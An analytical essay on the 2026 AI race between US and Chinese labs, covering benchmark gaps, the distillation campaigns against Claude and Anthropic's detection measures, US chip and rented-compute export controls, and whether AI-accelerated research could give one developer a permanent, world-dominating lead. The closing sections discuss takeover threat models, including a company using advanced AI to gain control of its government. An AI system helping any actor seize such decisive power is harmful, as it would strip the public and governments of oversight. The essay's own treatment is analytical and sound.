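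### The wider gap of autumn 2026

In July 2026, Chinese developers looked very close to the leaders. Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, third in the world. By late November, Tom's Hardware was reporting that the best Chinese model trailed the top model by 18 points. It attributed the Chinese developers' decline to scarcer chips and stronger defences against distillation.

| Date | Leading model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points |
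|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | 6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, 61 | Kimi K3, 57 | 4 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the July scores from an Artificial Analysis notice about Opus 5, and the two November scores from the Tom's Hardware article. The article's scores probably come from the version of the index in use in November, because its score of 20 for Inkling 2 Mini, a small American model, matches the one Artificial Analysis published.

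Scores can be compared only within the same version of the index, which changed between July and November, so the figures don't show that the gap more than quadrupled. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 when it came out on 1 September. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, which uses a later version, now gives the same model 50 points. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2*, version 4.3 combines ten tests, including office work, programming, physics and a quiz that penalises wrong guesses.

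A change of scale affects rankings less than points, and the rankings also suggest that China fell further behind. In July, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models ahead of Kimi K3, but by November Google and Meta were also ahead of the best Chinese model. New tests can change rankings too, however, and Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests.

A large gap in points may also be a short one in time. If Fable 5.1's revised score of 50 and Fable 5.2's 65 belong to the same version, Anthropic gained 15 points between two releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 47, would then be only three points below the best Anthropic model of early September. That would put it at least three months behind by late November, but not obviously nine. Tom's Hardware presents the nine-month figure as where the gap could go if the curbs on distillation work, so it is closer to a forecast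 than a measurement. The six to seven months attributed to Epoch AI is firmer, although it compares only one pair of models. It is also close to the average Chinese lag since 2023, so it would mean that China had lost the ground it gained by the summer, not that it was further behind than ever.

### A crowded frontier with different strengths

Leads in AI look different when measured by users' votes rather than test scores. Arena, a website where people vote between models, gives each model a rating like a chess player's. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of votes between them. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) used these ratings to study whether competition makes models equally good, and whether it makes them alike. They looked at 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, in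 eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing.

They began with a mathematical model in which each developer divides its investment among several skills. Its payoff is the share of comparisons it expects to win, averaged over rivals and weighted by the importance of each skill, minus the cost of the investment:

payoff = average over rivals of Σ *w*ₖ × *P*(win on skill *k*) − cost.

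Here *w*ₖ is the weight of skill *k*. The chance of winning on a skill depends on the difference between the two developers' abilities in it. If all developers turn money into skills in the same way, one stable outcome is that they all build the same model. If they have different talents, they may specialise.

In one of the paper's examples, two developers compete on two equally important skills, and each is four times as productive in one of them. Each puts all its money into its strong skill, winning two-thirds of the comparisons there and losing two-thirds on the other. Their models are therefore very different, but each wins half the time overall. A little more investment in the strong skill would raise a developer's overall win rate by 1/18 per unit, which is just enough to cover its cost. Investment in the weak skill would raise it by only 1/36 per unit, so neither developer would gain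 by changing its investment.

Raman and colleagues also show when followers will catch up. The main requirement is diminishing returns, meaning that the better a developer already is at something, the less it gains from further investment. A developer that is behind can then improve faster for the same money. It will still fail to catch up if the leader invests enough more or has a lasting advantage in turning money into ability.

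The leader's advantage also shrank in the Arena data. Between July 2024 and September 2026, its lead over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and its lead over the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so the narrowing was not just a result of each developer releasing more models. Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. If a developer was 10 points further behind in a category, its next model typically gained an extra 4.8 points there, after adjusting for the developer's usual record in that category and for the quarter of release. The relationship held for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study.

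Developers still had different strengths. After removing differences in overall quality, Raman and colleagues found that 29 of 104 developer-category pairs were either above average in every quarter or below average in every quarter. Hardly any pairs would be this consistent if strengths varied at random from quarter to quarter. Google and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI and Anthropic had a different profile. Specialisation first grew and then declined, so some of these differences may be fading.

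The study does not prove that leaderboards caused the convergence. Votes probably make models look closer together than hard tests do. If ten models all answer an everyday question well, voters will choose between them on style, even if only one could complete a week of difficult programming. The data end in September, before most of the autumn's changes. The paper is good evidence that more developers can now satisfy an ordinary user, but weaker evidence that they have matched the leader on the hardest work.

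### What the scores leave out

These comparisons leave out unreleased models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that nobody could evaluate Claude Mythos 5 independently because Anthropic did not release it to the public. Anthropic now describes Fable 5.2 as its most capable *generally available* model, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* also refers to a Mythos 5.2. Epoch AI's records include Google's unreleased AI Co-Mathematician, but with no score on the index.

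Safety filters also lower some leaders' scores. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5, the tester can have an older, weaker Claude model answer instead. This happened on about 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's test of Fable 5, so the published score reflects both models. That score is accurate for customers subject to the same filters, but it understates the capability of the model available to Anthropic's own researchers.

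Another source of error makes followers look closer to the leaders than they are. A developer can tune its model to well-known tests, raising its scores without improving the model as much at other work. Researchers check for this by comparing results on public tests with results on private ones that developers cannot see. According to the website Kimchi, Håvard Tveit Ihle's May 2026 analysis of 17 tests put open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Epoch AI warns that its own estimates of the gap may be too short for this reason.

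Developers can also choose which tests to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, on 19 of the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results. Artificial Analysis, using its own selection of tests, put GPT-5.6 Sol two points ahead of Kimi K3.

Tests also measure leads less well as scores approach 100%. By September 2026, Fable 5.1 had scored 91.4% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. A leader with that score has little room to show further improvement, and a follower that reaches 85% looks nearly as good. Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 4.0 of the test. Replacing a test in this way can make a gap seem to open suddenly when it had been growing unnoticed for months, which may explain some of the autumn's widening.

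### When being months behind matters

How much a lead on a capability index matters commercially depends on what customers need a model to do. A six-month-old model may write a routine letter as well as the newest one but fail completely at another task that the newest can do. A developer six months behind could therefore lose no customers in one market and all of them in another.

Followers' models seem adequate for much everyday work. Hindustan Times cites a report in which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, says people now widely see open-weight models as "good enough" for many tasks. It also gives the average cost per task of running models on Artificial Analysis's tests in July 2026, which was $0.04 for DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Fable. At those rates, a customer whose work DeepSeek can handle would pay almost 70 times as much to use Fable.

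Until recently, being behind mattered a great deal in the programming market. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the DeepSeek model that caused a stir in January 2025, but judges GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. This change matters even if the lag in months stayed the same, because the followers' models had become good enough that customers would pay for the work.

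Even among models of the same generation, results can differ greatly between fields. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 scored 53 on an index of engineering tasks, against 55 for GPT-5.5. On an index of strategy and operations, the best open-weight model scored only 38. Kimchi finds that the frontier models' advantage returns as tasks get longer and mistakes more serious. A small error rate matters little in a single answer but adds up over many dependent steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, compared with 90% for a model that is right 99.9% of the time.

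## How do followers catch up, and can leaders stop them?

A developer six months behind the leader can avoid ideas that failed, use published methods and run them on chips that have since become cheaper. Leaders want to remove these advantages. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic claimed to have made its models much harder to copy, and the American government restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

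### Why following costs less than leading

Followers often benefit most from learning that something works. A leader may spend months on a new training method without knowing whether it will work. Once the leader sells a product that depends on the method, its rivals know the problem has a solution, even if the leader explains nothing. DeepSeek's reasoning model followed OpenAI's by only four months, although OpenAI had kept most details about its model secret.

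Other knowledge is public. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. Followers gain even more from an open-weight model, since they can start from the finished parameters and skip the most expensive stage of training. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. California, home to several frontier developers, does not enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Leaders there can guard their code, but they can do little about what former employees remember, such as which experiments failed.

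Waiting saves money too, because chips and algorithms improve. If each year a dollar buys 40% more computing and better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result, building today's best model a year from now would cost 1 / (1.4 × 2), or about 36%, of the original price. Building it after six months would cost about 60%. This saving helps a company that is content to arrive late, but it does not help a follower overtake the leader, who can use the same chips and algorithms for its next model.

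Estimates of the total saving are rough. Denain and Wu put final training runs at 10% to 23% of research compute spending, so a follower could save at most 77% to 90% by skipping every experiment and training the same model. Real followers save less. Z.ai's share for final runs was close to OpenAI's, so it was evidently still paying for many experiments of its own.

The companies' accounts suggest a larger gap. At their 2025 rates, MiniMax would spend about $190 million a year on compute for research and training and Z.ai about $370 million, which is 95% and 91% less than the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent. Copying cannot explain the whole gap, since even a company that copied perfectly would save at most 90%. The two Chinese companies probably also trained smaller models, and they had trouble getting chips.

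### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation is the most disputed way for followers to catch up cheaply. Researchers give tasks to a capable "teacher" model, collect its answers and train a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. The answers are especially valuable if they include the teacher's reasoning. A worked solution to a hard mathematics problem gives the student every step to imitate, while the final answer alone teaches it little about how to solve the next problem.

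According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), frontier developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. In January 2025, DeepSeek openly distilled its R1 model, using its answers to train smaller open-weight models that Alibaba and Meta had released. The dispute is about companies that secretly distil a rival's model in violation of the rival's terms of service.

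Distillation replaces only part of the work of training a model. A teacher model's answers are most useful in *post-training*, the training on particular tasks that follows *pretraining* on enormous quantities of text. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Voice of America that obstacles to distillation would therefore mostly affect updates to existing models. A shortage of compute would do more harm to the large pretraining runs behind a new flagship model.

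### What Anthropic counted

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The numbers were much larger by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes distillation campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gives counts for five of them. The daily averages below are based on those counts and treat May to July as three full months.

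| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, which news reports rounded to nearly 200 million. Alibaba accounts for almost 80% of the total, but DeepSeek's daily rate was about half of Alibaba's during the two weeks that Anthropic measured. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax and SenseTime but gives no totals for them.

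Others have made accusations similar to Anthropic's. Two days before Anthropic's report, the FBI and two other American security agencies issued an alert naming six Chinese developers, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Anthropic's report names all of them except StepFun. OpenAI has also accused people associated with Moonshot, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story from late November.

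Moonshot rejects the idea that distillation explains its success. In July, before Anthropic published its September figures, it told China's National Business Daily that its Kimi K3 model's performance came from original changes to the architecture. It did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment in November.

Moonshot could have both collected Claude's answers and designed a better architecture, so Anthropic can tell from its records how much material left its servers but not how much of Kimi's improvement came from it. The counts also include exchanges that were not simply for training a model on Claude's answers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own, and that Z.ai used Claude mostly to clean up data it had already collected.

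Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in reasoning, programming and software tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns harvested. That makes it plausible that distillation helped. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has argued for tougher measures against them, so outside replication would be very useful. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* mentions unnamed experts who doubt that distillation alone explains how fast the Chinese developers have improved.

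### Restricting chips

The oldest barrier is on hardware, with the United States restricting exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, aims to limit China's ability both to buy such chips and to make them. In December 2024, it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the 2024 rules are meant to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

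In the two-company contest described earlier, these controls raise the follower's cost per unit of effort. If that cost doubles from 3 to 6 while the leader still pays 1, the follower cuts its effort from 6.25 units to about 2. Its chance of winning falls from 1/4 to 1/7, and its expected profit falls by two-thirds. The leader also cuts its effort, from 18.75 units to about 12. An American developer with American rivals close behind it would have less reason to do so.

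A ban can hurt a rich company more than a high price, because the company can pay double for its chips but cannot buy chips that nobody is allowed to sell it. Export controls have therefore pushed Chinese companies to look for other ways to get the same computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes three ways a company could do this: rent time on chips in somebody else's data centre, have chips diverted through a third country, or design its own chips and pay a foreign factory to make them.

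### Restricting rented compute

Renting was the easiest of these, because it appeared to be legal. In October 2023, the Bureau banned the export of chips to third countries if they were intended "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this covered a data centre that rented computing power to such a company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia was adding around three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years. That was about as much as Meta had worldwide at the beginning of 2024. He said much of the Malaysian capacity served ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

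The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and has three main parts.

- An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. A data centre that starts serving such companies later needs a licence too.
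- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exemption for American companies that file reports.
- Foreign factories have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a designer in a restricted country falls outside the controls.

The threshold for a "large amount" is 12 million units of total processing performance. The Bureau calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for 15,832 units. The threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

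That is enough for many experiments but not for a new flagship model. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours of chip time to train V3, its main model of December 2024, on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. With 758 chips, the same run would take about five months, and a model several times larger could take years. Splitting the work across data centres does not avoid the limit if they are digitally linked, because the rule counts their combined capacity.

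Enforcement depends on the sellers. A company that sells chips has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the Bureau presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead with the sale.

The rule still does not cover data centres inside the United States, since chips there have never left the country. Its legal basis is also open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls. The Bureau had also supported a bill in Congress to give it this authority, which suggests it once doubted that it already had it. It now says its 2023 rule already prohibited at least some of these arrangements.

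The rule also doesn't cut everyone off at once. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. According to VOA, guidance the Bureau issued on 1 December set a deadline of 17 February 2027 for some of these operators. The Bureau will decide each case separately, so the rule's effect depends partly on how many licences it grants.

### Blocking distillation

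A developer can make distillation harder by looking for groups of accounts that behave like a single customer, banning them together, and asking suspicious users to prove who they are. It can also show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, which keeps the answers useful to customers but makes them less useful for training a rival model.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests that new measures cut the amount of data distillers harvest by about 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and reports a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

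These are large reductions, but they start from a very high level. A 90% cut to a campaign the size of Alibaba's would leave 15 million exchanges, almost as many as Anthropic counted in February for three developers combined. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. The comparison is only approximate, because Anthropic measures the reduction by the amount of reasoning text that distillers extracted, not by exchanges. Anthropic also can't count extraction it doesn't detect, so if some distillers have found better ways to hide, the actual reduction is smaller than the measured one.

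Distillers can also switch to other models when one is well protected. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought the protection was weaker. One unnamed source told Reuters that Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta, as training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models has become harder to get.

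A single dominant developer could close this route by protecting its own models. When several companies have models near the frontier, it is hard for any one of them to prevent copying, because a follower can learn from whichever model is easiest to copy. The company with the strongest safeguards bears their cost, while followers keep most of the benefit of distillation.

### Withholding models and refusing customers

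A developer can avoid having to catch copiers by not offering a model to the public. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected customers can use. Withholding a model is probably the strongest protection a leader has, but it is expensive, because a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to compute needs sales, and a model loses value as rivals catch up. It also does not hide the model's existence, so followers still learn that such a model is possible.

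A leader may also refuse a particular customer. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes a program for writing software with AI. It proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX also owns xAI, so OpenAI would have been supplying models for a competitor's product.

When a leader cuts off a rival's product from its models, the product becomes less attractive to people who prefer those models. The rival may also lose the chance to see how customers use them. However, the leader gives up the income, and the rival can buy from other developers. Like safeguards against distillation, this works best when the leader offers something that nobody else can. It can also push the rival to develop its own models sooner.

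### The test of autumn 2026

If the barriers work, Chinese developers should by now be missing deadlines. The Business Times reports that Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so by the 26th. It also reports that Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expects to need twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Most of the important claims come from people Reuters does not name.

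| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Z.ai missed a planned November release of GLM-5.5 | Two unnamed people |
| Safeguards against distillation were part of the reason | One of those two people |
| The November rule could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later | The same person |
| Moonshot would need a year or more between major releases without overseas compute, and Kimi K4 could slip to mid-2027 | One unnamed person who knows its operations |
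| Safeguards have slowed Moonshot, which now distils models from Google and Meta | Another unnamed person |
| Kimi K3's gains came from a new architecture | Moonshot, on the record |
| GLM-5.4 performs like models about three to four times its size | Z.ai, on the record |
| New safeguards cut harvested data by 90% to 99% | Anthropic, on the record |

VOA repeated the claims about delays but attributed them to Reuters, so its story does not independently confirm them. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

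The November rule is unlikely to explain why Z.ai missed a November date, since it came into force on the 19th and gave existing providers another 90 days. Safeguards against distillation are a more likely cause, because Anthropic had tightened its defences by mid-October. But Reuters' source blames them for only part of the delay, and large training projects often run late for ordinary reasons. The reporting also mentions a hope of finishing GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, so the November date may never have been firm.

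Moonshot had released a major model every six months, with Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so its next would not be late until after about January 2027. The twelve-month figure is a forecast that depends on Moonshot losing all its overseas compute, which could still happen. The Information reported in November that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal to use advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Moonshot declined to comment. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

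A longer interval between releases would put Moonshot further behind, even if each new model were as competitive as before. Suppose each model is three months behind the frontier at release. If releases are six months apart, the lag grows from three months to nine before the next release and averages six. If they are twelve months apart, it grows from three to fifteen and averages nine. Smaller updates in between would reduce these figures, but safeguards against distillation are likely to slow those updates.

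Chinese models slipped in the rankings between July and November. That fits the claim that safeguards had begun to work, but changes to the tests and strong new models from American developers during the same period could also explain the decline. The rule on rented compute came too late to have caused it.

### Domestic chips and smaller models

The usual objection to these barriers is that followers respond by learning to manage without the leader. If Chinese companies cannot rent American chips, they have more reason to buy Chinese ones, which gives Chinese chipmakers the money and experience to improve. A shortage of compute also gives Chinese AI developers more reason to design efficient models.

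Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, so he expects the new rule to affect developers differently. One of Reuters' unnamed sources says Moonshot now plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

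Domestic chips cannot yet fully replace foreign ones. Triolo says China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training, and an unnamed person who knows Moonshot's operations told Reuters that compute available in China could not replace what the company rents overseas. Using the chips for a long training run is harder than using them to answer customers' questions, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks or months and frequent faults can waste much of that time. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei-based systems can handle such runs at close to the level of leading Western developers. The stricter test Chan proposes is how well a Chinese model performs when trained entirely on domestic chips.

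American policy also tries to block followers from turning to domestic chips. The earlier controls restrict the equipment and memory that China needs to make advanced chips, and the November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories.

Z.ai's GLM-5.4 is a better example of the turn towards efficiency. The company released it on 23 November, four days after the rule took effect. It builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. But the claim comes from the company selling the model, and parameter count is a poor guide to capability.

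An improvement in efficiency may not bring a follower closer for long, because the leader can copy it. In the contest, if a better design halves the follower's cost from 3 to 1.5, its chance of winning rises from 25% to 40%. If the leader then adopts the design and halves its own cost too, the follower's chance drops back to 25%. Z.ai and its Chinese competitors publish most of their best models as open weights, which makes their designs easy to study. An efficient method helps a follower most if the leader cannot use it or does not notice it.

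There is also little evidence that the barriers caused the new design. Every developer, including those with plenty of chips, wants more capability from each chip. Scarcity makes the search for efficient designs more urgent but leaves less compute for the experiments that find them. It is hard to tell from one model which effect is stronger.

### Slower and redirected, but still competing

Anthropic's safeguards and similar efforts at OpenAI have probably slowed some Chinese developers. The unnamed sources' accounts, Z.ai's missed date and the fall in the rankings are all evidence of this, although each has another possible explanation. The effect of the November rule is still mostly a prediction. It should appear in 2027, when developers that planned to rent large clusters need them for their next flagship models, and it will be smaller if the Bureau grants many licences.

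There is no sign that the barriers have made any company quit. Z.ai released a new model within days of the rule, and Moonshot has been looking for more compute to rent in Europe. The rule also applies to data centres there, which limits how much renting in Europe can help, but the search suggests that Moonshot is not preparing to give up. So far, these companies seem to have concluded that they need different suppliers.

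The best-documented effect is that followers switch to substitutes. When one American model became harder to copy, Z.ai moved to others. As American chips become harder to rent, developers turn to Huawei and to smaller models. These substitutes are worse for now, or the companies would have chosen them earlier, so switching slows them down. Chan expects the performance gap to widen in the near term and China's AI industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. If he is right, the controls are most effective while Chinese developers still depend on American chips, and each year of enforcement gives them more reason to end that dependence.

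## Could AI that speeds up AI research make a lead permanent?

Followers can catch up partly because the leader's progress is limited by how fast its researchers can work. If AI takes over much of that work, the leader's best model also becomes its best tool for building the next one. The argument that this recursive self-improvement would make a lead permanent has four steps.

1. A developer puts its best model to work on research, where it writes code, runs experiments and analyses the results.
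2. The next model arrives sooner. It is also better at research, so the one after it arrives sooner still.
3. The leader has each new model before its rivals have anything as good, so it always has the strongest research help.
4. Its lead grows with every round until followers can no longer close the gap by copying or by spending more.

The leader might then hold a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala, 2016, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*). A leader that could dominate the world might be too cautious or ethical to try. A lead can also be permanent without being decisive. A developer that always stayed six months ahead would keep first place, but it could dictate to its rivals only if six months of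 progress made it overwhelmingly more powerful.

### The same lag in a faster race

If capability doubles every *d* months and a follower stays *L* months behind, the leader is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower. The table shows this ratio for a six-month lag. The last column shows the lag that would keep the leader 2.8 times as capable.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a six-month lag | Lag needed to hold the advantage at 2.8 times |
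|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 18 months |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 6 months |
| 2 months | 8 times | 3 months |
| 1 month | 64 times | 6 weeks |

In the last row, the follower still matches each of the leader's models six months later, but the gap in power between their models has grown a great deal. To keep that gap from growing, the follower would have to cut its lag to six weeks. Faster research alone may not achieve that, since building data centres and getting chips also take time.

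This calculation requires a measure of capability that can double, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model that handles tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as powerful in every sense. Epoch AI's index does not measure capability in doublings. Its average gap of 8 points in early 2026 would grow to 16 if the frontier moved twice as fast and the follower stayed the same amount of time behind.

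### Would a lead of months be enough?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a lead could become permanent even if AI improved gradually. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years, and he thinks that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. No country ever got 30 years ahead of its contemporaries, but if AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be equivalent. He estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over in this scenario.

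In a simple model by Kokotajlo, a project can lead without out-innovating the rest of the world combined, contrary to a common objection. Every project in the model can use all public discoveries as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets is ahead of everyone, even if the others discover far more between them. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they still depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union, for example, had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

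In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet", and the leader's advantage shrinks to six months partway through. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, they would equal only 5 to 50 years. By his 30-year standard, a six-month lead would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later reported a more serious mistake that he had found himself, which was confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader's stock of ideas grows faster than its rivals', but its lead in time stays the same. He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

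If most progress is public, the lead in time shrinks. Say the leader is 100 ideas ahead of a follower that gains 100 ideas a month, which puts the follower one month behind. Public research then accelerates until the follower gains 1,000 ideas a month, while the leader's secrets increase its lead to 150 ideas. The lead in ideas has grown by half, but the follower is now less than five days behind.

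Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive advantage is much less likely when progress is spread across many projects. He still thought that a company doing about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain one. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose view he was disputing, agreed that a major power might get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight its government if it could gain control of it, for instance by lobbying with the help of advanced AI.

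His correction also leaves open which kind of lead gives a developer power. When a reader suggested that the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo said "Maybe" and admitted his model was "a bit janky". If the reader is right, a follower only days behind could still be in danger.

### Can a follower use the leader's model?

The four-step argument assumes that only the leader can use its AI for research. But if OpenAI paid for a model that built a better one, which in turn built a third, and then sold access to the third, a rival could use that model to develop a fourth without having paid for the research behind the first three. Unlike in distillation, the rival would use the model as a researcher and would not need to train on its answers, so safeguards against copying would not necessarily stop it.

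A leader can respond by keeping its best models for its own researchers and selling weaker or more specialised ones. It can also limit how much each customer uses a model, which would hinder rivals if automated research needs a lot of computing. A rival could get around both measures by stealing a model's parameters.

Anthropic already has strong models that outsiders cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that all three are better than any model the public has seen. The information comes from a study of Anthropic published on 5 November by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. By then, the first of the three had been finished for about three months. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2,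 which came out a few days later, may be one of them.

If the leader held back every model for three months, it would have a lasting advantage, but that advantage would not necessarily grow. If capability doubled every four months, the leader's researchers would have tools about 1.7 times as capable as those a follower could rent, compared with eight times as capable if it doubled every month. Secrecy therefore becomes more valuable as research accelerates.

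Anthropic also keeps its methods secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is close to what Kokotajlo meant by going quiet, although Anthropic still sells strong models and lets outsiders learn that the speed-up is possible.

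### How strong must the feedback be?

Even full automation of AI research would not guarantee ever-faster progress, because new ideas may become harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI could speed up its own progress without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their basic model has three quantities:

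- *a* is the percentage change in the rate of new algorithmic improvements when existing algorithms become 1% more efficient, leaving aside any help from AI.
- *b* is the percentage change in that rate when AI models become 1% more capable.
- *c* is the percentage change in the models' capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

Acceleration sustains itself if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

With the made-up values *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5, the total is 0.8. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms would then raise the yearly amount of improvement by 74%. That amount would have to double to keep percentage growth constant, so the percentage growth rate would fall. If *b* rises to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1. Doubling efficiency would then slightly more than double the yearly amount of improvement, and the percentage growth rate would rise.

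The same threshold affects whether a lead grows or shrinks. A follower that repeats the leader's progress six months later is behind by whatever the leader gained in the last six months. The leader's advantage therefore shrinks when percentage growth in capability slows and increases when it speeds up. Self-sustaining acceleration in capability would widen the gap in power even between two developers that were equally good at research.

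Cunningham and his co-authors calculate that AI would reach this threshold if each extra point on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents (AI systems that write and test software by themselves) came into use. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be strengthening. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and they stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

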